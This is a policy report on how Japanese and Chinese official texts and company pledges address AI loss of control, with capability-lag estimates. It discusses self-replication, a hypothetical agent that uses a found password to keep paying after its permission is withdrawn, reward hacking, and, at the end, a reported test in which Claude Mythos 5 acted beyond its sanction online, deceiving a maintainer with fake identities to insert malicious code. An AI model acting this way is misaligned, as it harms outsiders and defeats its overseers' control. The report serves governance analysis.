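The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process after their 2023 summit in that city. In October 2023 their leaders issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions include managing risks before release, reporting a system's limits, protecting it from theft and labelling AI-generated content.

Under the first action, developers test their systems inside the company and through independent outsiders. They do this in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, especially before release. The code then names seven kinds of risk that developers promise to consider when they design these tests:

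1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
2. offensive cyber capabilities
3. dangers to health and safety, including from systems that control machinery or interfere with critical infrastructure
4. models that copy themselves, or "self-replicate", or train other models
5. harm to individuals and communities, such as bias and breaches of privacy
6. threats to democratic values and human rights
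7. chain reactions that could seriously affect a whole city or community

The fourth entry means the code covers loss of control, but only when a system copies itself, which is one way it might escape its operators. The wording would not cover an agent that stayed on its own server and disabled its monitoring. The entry also doesn't specify that the copying happens without permission, so it could include a model that spreads because a person ordered it to. It still gives a tester something definite to look for, which "controllability" does not.

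Under the fourth action, developers share information about dangerous capabilities, including unintended ones, and about attempts to get around safeguards. These are attempts by "AI actors" (AI 関係者), meaning the people and organisations involved with AI, so this part concerns misuse rather than loss of control. Unintended capabilities could include an ability to escape control, but the code leaves that to the developer's interpretation.

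The code is rated level 3 because it ties self-replication to testing. Like Naver's 2024 framework, it would drop to level 2 if level 3 required a code to describe the test. None of its eleven actions sets a capability threshold or a result that would require a developer to withhold a model. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments include limits but don't name a risk of this kind, so a developer that followed both documents would still have to work out how those limits apply to self-replication.

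### How the ministries use the code

The Japanese ministries' guidelines reproduce, for all companies, the twelve general principles that came out of the same G7 process as the code. These principles discuss risk broadly, and the only specific risk they mention is disinformation. The code's line on self-replication appears only in the section for developers of advanced AI. The draft of version 1.2 seems to make that line easier to find, because it sets out the code's actions in full, while the previous main text had short summaries.

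The ministries appear to have weakened their request. The draft shows both the old wording, that developers of advanced AI "should comply with" the code (遵守すべき), and the new wording, that it is "desirable to refer to" it (参照することが望ましい). In their overview of the final version, the ministries also tell these developers only to refer to the code. The March slides describe such edits as changes to the documents cited and give no further reason.

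A developer can refer to a list of risks, decide that self-replication doesn't apply to its model, and test for something else. The code is therefore at level 3 for a company that commits to it, but only at level 2 as the guidelines present it. Korea's explanatory notes on its national ethics principles are also at level 2, for the same reason.

| Official text | Level | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
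| Guidelines, safety measures for all companies | 1 | 制御可能性 ("controllability") |
| Guidelines, measures for developers and providers | 2, for robots only | 連動するロボットの制御不能 ("linked robots becoming uncontrollable") |
| Guidelines, new risks of agents | 1, close to 2 | 制御の困難化 ("control becoming more difficult") |
| Guidelines, table of risks | 0 | 悪用 ("misuse"), 過度な依存 ("excessive dependence") |
| Guidelines, section on the Hiroshima code | 2 | 自己複製 ("self-replication"), with advice to "refer to" the code |
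| Hiroshima code | 3, no test described | 自己複製 ("self-replication"), as a risk to consider in testing |

The table covers only official texts. A company's own code may be stronger or weaker, but the same terms can help classify it. A promise of 人間による制御 (control by people) would put the company at level 1. A warning about 制御の喪失 (loss of control) would put it at level 2, as would 制御不能 (uncontrollable) if it referred to an AI system acting outside human direction. The term 人間中心 (human-centred) would not put it at either level by itself.

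### What companies have reported to the OECD

A company that follows the Hiroshima code can report on its practices through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes the reports. The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2025) lists seven Japanese organisations that had already said they would take part: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI developer. Hitachi, Sony and the model developer Sakana AI were not on that first list.

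All seven companies submitted reports, as they had said they would. According to the OECD's list of submitted reports, NTT filed on 11 April 2025, NEC on 15 April, SoftBank on 16 April, KDDI on 18 April, Fujitsu on 22 April and Rakuten on 23 April. Preferred Networks filed in the same quarter. The list also includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to a University of Tokyo event record (2026), 20 organisations from seven countries had published reports by November 2025, and Japan had more participating companies than any other country.

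This is a good record for a voluntary scheme, and better than that of the Seoul commitments. But the Seoul commitments are harder to fulfil, because signatories promised to set limits on their own models, while participants in the OECD scheme describe what they already do.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* uses structured questions based on the code's eleven actions. Its topics include risk management and information security, transparency, incident management, content authentication and safety research. None of the section headings mentions loss of control or self-replication. A company could describe its review committee, security team and risk-ranking method in detail without discussing whether its models might evade control.

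The OECD doesn't vouch for companies' answers. It lists participants on its website, but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that this is not an endorsement or certification. Filing a report is evidence of openness by Fujitsu and NTT, but not evidence that either company tests agents for loss of control. The reports from April 2025 also predate the agent incidents of 2026. The annual updates that the OECD encourages would be the natural place to address those incidents.

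The Japanese ministries promote the scheme partly for its benefits inside a company. Participants have reported better cooperation between teams, clearer internal communication, a way to compare their governance with international standards, and a better view of where they spend resources on risk. These are sensible reasons for an executive to agree to take part, but they don't include finding a risk that the company had overlooked.

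The OECD has since produced a second version of the framework, which it says is meant to attract a wider range of organisations. The Japanese ministries already tell providers that they can answer most of the questions. More reports would make comparison easier, but reports from firms that install chatbots would add little about self-replication. The questions on dangerous capabilities matter most for the few companies that train advanced models.

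Japanese companies also describe their practices in the ministries' appendix, which has case studies from the city of Kobe and ten companies, including NEC, Toshiba, Panasonic, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT DATA. Of these six, all but Panasonic revised their entries for version 1.2. According to the slides, the revisions cover how the companies analyse risks and how they have adapted their organisation and rules as AI spreads. So a company's ethics principles may be its least informative document. A reader who wants to know whether Fujitsu has considered loss of control can compare its principles with its OECD report and case study, and ask the company about any differences.

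### The case for leaving it to companies

The ministries give three reasons for making their guidance non-binding. Japan's population is ageing and its workforce shrinking, so it needs AI to do more of the work. Laws take time to write and bring into force, and the technology changes in the meantime. Detailed rules could also hold back innovation. The ministries prefer to set goals and let companies choose how to reach them, reviewing their choices as the risks change.

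The ministries don't expect good intentions to be enough. In the draft, they warn that a company may lose business and struggle to maintain its value if society considers its efforts inadequate. They therefore say executives should treat AI governance as an investment. They add that companies operating across borders should follow local laws, and that some countries evaluate advanced systems before release.

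The argument about speed has some merit. The ministries added agents to their guidelines without waiting for parliament, and Japan's AI Safety Institute could revise its evaluation guide in July 2026 in the same way. But an annual revision is still slow for this subject. The ministries have chosen to issue advice on groups of agents at least a year after they identified the need for it.

The argument about innovation is an objection to detailed duties, so it doesn't apply to adding a twenty-second example to the table of risks. The ministries could take the wording from the code they already reproduce. Some members of their expert panels wanted more of this kind of help. The March slides record a suggestion that the guidelines state which risks each type of company needs to deal with, and give examples, so that companies can plan effective measures. Another concern was that the guidelines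 were becoming too long for small businesses and local governments, which is a reason to keep additions short.

Reputation is the weakest part of the official case. Customers can punish a company for a racist chatbot because they see what it writes, but they can't see an agent try to keep its access during an internal test, and a company that finds this has a commercial reason to stay quiet. Public pressure would work better if companies had to answer a direct question about such behavior. The OECD could add one to its form, such as whether a developer has tested its models for self-replication and what it found. Until then, a Japanese company can take part in the scheme, follow the ministries' advice and keep a good reputation without telling the public whether its agents stop when told to.

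## Chinese companies' pledges and the state's warnings

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Seven months later, a new version of the pledge replaced that phrase with a line about abuse. Chinese officials, meanwhile, became more explicit about the risk. A standards committee recommended emergency stops for AI systems in September 2025, and Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control in July 2026. Officials now write about the risk more openly than the companies do, though mainly in documents that developers don't have to follow.

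### The six commitments of December 2024

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) came from the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Companies endorsed them on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety.

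Several well-known developers appear in the English list under unfamiliar names. Beijing Volcano Engine belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Shanghai Xiyu is the company behind MiniMax. "Beijing DeepQuest" is a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu also signed.

The companies made six promises:

1. They appoint a safety leader and a team, set "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risks throughout development and use, and take precautions when they release open-source models.
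2. They have specialists test and attack each model before its release or update.
3. They protect training data from tampering and keep users' data private.
4. They monitor the hardware and software that run their models, look for security holes and prepare for incidents.
5. They tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. They research the safety of advanced applications and share their findings.

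The "baselines" in the first promise resemble the thresholds in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, but the Chinese signatories don't promise to hold back a model that crosses a baseline. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, considers this the main difference between two otherwise similar texts. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese pledge is more thorough than the Seoul commitments on data, infrastructure and open-source releases.

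A test for loss of control would fit under the second promise. But for large models, the signatories give priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law. A tester could follow these priorities by checking whether a model gives sound medical advice, without ever running a behaviour test.

The fourth promise might limit the damage from an accident. If the Seoul trading company's payment agent started a copy of itself on a rented server, good monitoring could reveal the traffic, and staff would know from the incident plan whom to call. The security tests are less relevant because they simulate an intruder trying to get in, and the payment agent would already be inside.

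### "Uncontrollable elements"

In the sixth commitment, companies pledge to assess security risks, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", in new fields of application. They give as examples agents based on large models and "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that AI operates.

Agents and robots are the right systems to worry about because they can act after someone has told them to stop. But the phrase "uncontrollable elements" is vague enough to include ordinary accidents, such as a robot slipping on a wet floor. Because the commitment is to research, a company could also keep it by publishing a general paper on agents, without testing its own product.

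The pledge therefore narrowly reaches level 2 on the four-level scale, like the Japanese guidelines' phrase about robots becoming uncontrollable. The signatories' promise to "assess" the risk is an argument for level 3, which the Hiroshima code reached by linking self-replication to testing. But the signatories assess whole fields of application, while developers who follow the Hiroshima code test their own systems.

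The pledge has no binding enforcement, but its organisers followed up on it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and evaluation datasets. According to Concordia AI, CAICT cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged the companies to share their risk evaluation methods. Those frameworks give detailed examples of how the two developers handle dangerous capabilities.

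### What changed in July 2025

CAICT and several partners presented an expanded text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The framework's first five commitments are almost the same as those in the earlier text.

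| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Six | Seven |
| Risks named in the sixth | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" | "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields" |
| Systems named in the sixth | Agents and robots | None |
| International cooperation | No separate commitment | New seventh commitment |
| Signatories | 17 companies, listed by name | No list with the text |
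| Level | 2, narrowly | 0 |

CAICT described the new material as covering the prevention of frontier risks. In the revised sixth commitment, companies now promise to prevent such risks as well as study them. But the only frontier risk it names is 滥用 (abuse), which involves a person misusing AI. The new text still calls for AI to be "people-centered", which is too general to count as a requirement for human oversight.

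Naver made a similar change a year later. The Chinese drafters gave no reason for theirs. They may have been tidying up an awkward sentence, since they also removed its references to bias and discrimination. Nothing in the 2025 text prompts a safety team to study agents that people cannot control.

Accounts of who signed the new version are hard to reconcile. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that five companies that had not signed in December 2024 signed the update. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from the second round.

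DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it changed its mind. The text presents the members of CnAISDA as its initiators, and the founding members that Concordia AI lists are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, not companies. The original signatories may not have had to sign again. If DeepSeek did stay out, its last joint pledge is the one from 2024, which is stronger on loss of control than the later text.

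### Nine developers

The table rates each company at the highest level it reaches through a joint pledge. This is lenient, because a company can sign a joint pledge without writing any rules for its own models.

| Company | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | Seoul commitments | Level through joint pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Signed | Not signed | 2, narrowly |
| Tencent | Signed | Not signed | 2, narrowly |
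| Baidu | Signed | Not signed | 2, narrowly |
| Huawei | Signed | Not signed | 2, narrowly |
| ByteDance | Signed through Volcano Engine | Not signed | 2, narrowly |
| Zhipu | Signed | Signed | 2, narrowly |
| MiniMax | Signed | Signed | 2, narrowly |
| DeepSeek | Signed | Not signed | 2, narrowly |
| Moonshot | Not signed | Not signed | 0 |

Moonshot would stay at level 0 even if it was one of the five companies that joined in July 2025, because the text they signed is at level 0. The Seoul commitments are also at level 0, so they don't raise Zhipu's or MiniMax's level.

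The companies' own safety frameworks are a better guide, and here the Chinese developers lagged well behind the leading American ones. In November 2025, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compared eight developers against the EU's code of practice. It listed a safety framework for each of the five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (Zhipu's international name). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, found major gaps in the completeness of safety frameworks at all three Chinese companies, as well as at Meta and xAI. Weak safety practice isn't limited to China. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), DeepSeek failed overall, but so did xAI and the French developer Mistral.

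Some of these companies took further steps in 2026, mostly against misuse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, a delay the Chinese pledge doesn't require. October issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* cover Moonshot's curbs on offensive cyber use of its Kimi models, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking by agents. Reward hacking means finding a shortcut that scores well without doing the job. The payment agent's ways of keeping overdue invoices at zero would be an example. DeepSeek's work concerns one cause of loss of control, but it doesn't test whether people can stop the agent.

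DeepSeek may also have tested for loss of control, a risk its public promises barely mention. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite a South China Morning Post report that the company had evaluated frontier risks without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues add that the evaluation reportedly covered self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities.

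Chang and Hsiao say Beijing's caution leads Chinese companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. A Chinese company's silence is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than a Korean company's would be, though it is just as unhelpful to outsiders.

### Three meanings of "controllable"

Chinese companies and officials often promise that AI will be 可控 (controllable). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In company codes, it matters whether the word means control of an AI system, of its supply, or of what it says or does.

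In one passage of his 2026 speech, Xi calls for AI to be 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), then asks that it remain "always under human control". The second phrase makes clear that "controllable" here refers to human oversight of the AI system.

The phrase 自主可控 (self-reliant and controllable), common in Chinese technology policy, usually refers to secure supply, out of fear that a foreign government or supplier will cut off chips or software. A company could meet this standard with domestic chips and its own code and still run a model that does not follow its operators' instructions.

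Regulators test control of content most closely. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a national standard from 2025 covers 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and instead described the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's named some, but also promoted government-sponsored ones. These models are fairly controllable by the standards of a regulator concerned with content.

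Suppose the Seoul trading company opens an office in Shanghai and buys its payment agent from a Chinese developer. The agent's supply is secure because it runs on Chinese chips. Its answers are acceptable because the model behind it has passed the regulator's tests and refuses to discuss Taiwanese independence. But the accountant still can't stop it from making payments after withdrawing its permission, because it has found the administrator's password.

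Colville thinks Western readers have mistaken the 2024 pledge for agreement on catastrophic risk. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standard with the 2,000 questions, so they probably had political content in mind when they promised to make AI safe. That is a good reason for caution about the pledge as a whole, but it is less convincing for "uncontrollable elements". The phrase appears beside bias and discrimination, and robots are among the examples, so it more naturally refers to physical malfunction or loss of control than to a politically unacceptable answer.

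A company's promise of "safe, reliable and controllable" AI should therefore reach level 1 only if the nearby text describes people supervising the system. Xi used the same three words elsewhere in the speech, in a sentence comparing AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability", but that sentence doesn't show which kind of control he meant.

### What Framework 2.0 recommends

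The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is much more specific. It comes from the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, both of which are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Its acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). At least two signatories of the 2024 pledge therefore had a connection to a document that covers loss of control, and would find it hard to claim they were unaware of the risk.

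The framework covers nearly thirty risks. Loss of control comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which calls for a "human control system" at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. The framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Zhang and colleagues note that the 2025 version adds "prevent loss of control" to its governance principles.

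The drafters also use "loss of control" to describe misuse. They warn of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons because they fear that terrorists could use AI to obtain the knowledge. They recommend keeping sensitive material out of the training data.

The two main safeguards, human approval and circuit breakers, both have limits. People may approve an agent's decisions without reading them, and a circuit breaker on a company's own computers would not stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere.

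Open-weight models make an emergency stop even harder. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot shut it down. The framework describes a related problem, that defects in an open model can spread to the products other companies build on it. It proposes stronger assessment of such defects, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Developers like DeepSeek and Z.ai may be able to stop a dangerous model reliably only before they publish it.

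Framework 2.0 is at level 2. It links loss of control to specific safeguards, but developers can ignore them, just as they can ignore the similar advice in the notes to Korea's ethics principles.

TC260 released a newer version, Framework 3.0, in September 2026. It includes the warning about AI's "self-accelerating trend" that Thorbecke reported. In the same month, Concordia AI covered a separate warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control.

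These frameworks matter most if TC260 turns them into technical standards. Sheehan and Singer expect this to happen much faster in China than in the United States, and note that standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect within months of a draft plan. Progress on loss of control has been slower. The January 2025 plan proposed a guide to building safety guardrails against the risk, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. In 2026 a standards report on agents proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also includes "system intervention mechanisms", which could become the basis for a rule on stopping an agent.

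### Xi's call to forestall loss of control

Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The official bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), discusses control twice. Xi first calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. Near the end, he asks for oversight to become more precise as AI advances and says that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控).

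Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi had warned about the risk at a Politburo meeting in January, but was speaking about future technologies in general. Other Chinese officials had raised the subject earlier. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements.

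Arcesati thinks Xi's phrase probably refers to AI systems going wrong, but finds no clear sign that China's leaders share many safety researchers' worry about models with goals of their own. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" may be a hint, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. The day before the speech, an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal described human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. That is closer to a worry about dependence on AI than about an agent that resists its operators.

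In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group says that Chinese leaders used to treat the safety of foundation models as a distant problem because Chinese models were behind, but are paying more attention now that those models are approaching the frontier. This fits Huawei executive Eric Xu's argument that developers will feel the risks once they are strong enough. But the president's warning came two months before Xu said that Chinese AI was not yet powerful enough, so the two men may disagree about how close Chinese developers are to that point.

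In the speech, Xi named no company and set no deadline, test or penalty. He also encouraged open-source AI without explaining how anyone would stop a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China still expects the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. If regulators do this, the speech will have had more effect than the companies' pledge.

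### Yellow lines and red lines

The most detailed Chinese text on loss of control is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI rather than from a ministry or a large technology company. It was published in July 2025, at about the time the industry pledge lost its reference to uncontrollable elements.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the two organisations set two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning. When a model approaches one, its developer adds protection and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The framework's detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control put it at level 3.

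Developers start assessing risk before training by predicting a model's abilities from its planned size and data. They test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and developers check whether a model crosses it with question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. These sets test subject content, so the same approach would not work for loss of control.

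In an invented example, the payment agent's developer might draw the yellow line at searching a simulated office for passwords nobody gave the agent. The red line would be using such a password to keep paying after the accountant has withdrawn the agent's permission. The developer would have to fix an agent that crossed the yellow line before continuing, and could not release one that crossed the red line.

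Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the framework as an example for other developers. According to AI Frontiers, they applied it to Chinese and foreign models, using testing software from the UK's AI safety institute, and published their analysis. A company that adopted the framework would need to publish thresholds for its own models. Four months after the framework's release, the Future of Life Institute's comparison still listed no document with such thresholds for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

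The framework makes it harder for Chinese developers to dismiss thresholds for loss of control as a purely foreign idea, because a leading state-backed laboratory has now published a set of them in Shanghai.

### Which official texts bind a developer

One defence of the companies' silence on loss of control is that the problem is the government's responsibility. If so, some official text should require developers to look for it. The table compares the main candidates, mostly as Zhang and colleagues describe them.

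| Official text | Does it bind developers? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes, for public services that can influence opinion | Registration and a security assessment before launch |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Yes | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| Basic security standard, April 2025 | Formally a recommendation | 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and reliability |
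| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | No | Ten kinds of incident and four levels of severity |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | No | Loss of control, with circuit breakers |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | No | A call to forestall loss of control |

China's binding rules for AI developers contain little about loss of control, which is named only in advice or political direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the country's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophic risks. Even the emergency guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, although the national emergency plan now lists AI alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

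A developer that wants customers in China can't treat the security standard's 2,000 questions as optional, even if the standard's status suggests it could. A company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration before launching it to the public, and Colville writes that the model has to meet the administration's standards.

By July 2026, a Cyberspace Administration campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Rules on human-like AI services took effect the same month. The state can make companies test for a risk and punish those that don't, but so far it has used that power mainly on content and on how chatbots treat their users.

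Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, not as a research priority. A company with that attitude will run the tests the regulator requires, but no binding rule in the table clearly requires a test for loss of control. The Asia Society also expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress with the authorities, who are more interested in content and possibly in joint work against misuse.

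Some officials and state researchers rank the risk fairly low. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that highly advanced AI could escape control but gave this medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Opinion may be shifting, since CAICT, which organised the industry pledge, added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The latest version of the pledge does not include loss of control.

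The best argument for relying on the state is that formal law matters less in China than elsewhere. Companies tend to follow the government's priorities before a rule exists, and earlier promises by the AI Industry Alliance helped shape binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to Singer. Xi's speech could therefore change company practice without a new law. But companies can only anticipate a rule if they know roughly what it will require. An engineer at Tencent can't work out from "forestall loss of control" which test to run or which result should stop a release.

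A law might eventually do so. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, called for faster work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree's digest. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers keep a safety framework with thresholds. They argue that this would fit the prevention and monitoring stages of China's existing emergency system.

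The filing process offers a quicker route, because the Cyberspace Administration already examines models before launch and could ask for a behaviour test along with the answers to 2,000 questions. The test would cover chatbots and agents released to the public, but not models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, where an agent could escape its operators' control months before any filing.

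## Are the companies' systems capable enough for the risk to matter?

Eric Xu of Huawei has argued that Chinese AI is not yet powerful enough to pose the dangers American developers describe. If so, a company that doesn't build frontier AI has a fair reason to leave loss of control out of its AI code. The argument is weak for the leading Chinese developers, whose models trail the best American ones by months, and stronger for Korean and Japanese developers of smaller models. It fails for companies that build agents on other firms' models, because they can buy access to frontier models.

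### How far behind the best Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka took each open model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

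This count covers only models the public can use. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the most capable systems is probably larger.

Other measures are less favourable to China. *Chinese Models All Fall out of the Top 10* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports Artificial Analysis's main index as of 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and ranked twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. In January the gap had been four points. It widened partly because the index now gives 55% of its weight to complex agent tasks. But six points of the gap opened in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. VnExpress's *China's Open AI Models May Be Weaker than Estimated* (2026) had already reported disappointing results from new Artificial Analysis tests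 in November. Because loss of control mainly concerns agents, an index weighted towards agent tasks is the more relevant of the two.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cybersecurity, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's analysis for the research institute Epoch AI (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Estimates of the overall lag vary. Tom's Hardware, citing a Mozilla report, puts it at four months (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*), while Ahmed (2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

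Even so, the Chinese models are not weak. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### What a lag of months means in task length

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

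A lag in months then converts into a ratio:

leader's horizon ÷ trailing model's horizon = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

Raschka's 93 days are about 3.1 months, so the leader's horizon would be about 1.8 times as long (2^0.85). The last column assumes that the leader's horizon is 27 hours.

| Estimate of the lag | Ratio | Trailing model's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Raschka) | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 4 months (Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware) | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
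| 6–7 months, cybersecurity only (Barry) | 3.2–3.8 | 7–8.5 hours |
| Up to 9 months (Ahmed) | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |

Even with the longest lag, a Chinese model has a horizon of nearly five hours, compared with about one hour for the best model anywhere in March 2025. By the same formula, a developer would have to be about 17 months behind to have a horizon of only one hour.

These figures are rough because the lags and the horizons come from different tests. A model three months behind on Artificial Analysis's index may be further behind on METR's tasks, and recent results on complex agent work suggest that some Chinese models are. The ratios are more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error in the human completion times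 could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 15 hours in the table could be anywhere from 6.5 to 34.5.

Equal ratios between time horizons don't mean equal steps in ability either. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

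Models' time horizons on real work are probably much shorter than those extrapolated from METR's measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Judgement is another weak point. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

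A time horizon measures how well a model completes assigned work, not whether it stays within its permissions while doing so.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some leading models took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations during tests in July 2026. AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

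In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm, though it said several cases came close to causing it.

The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

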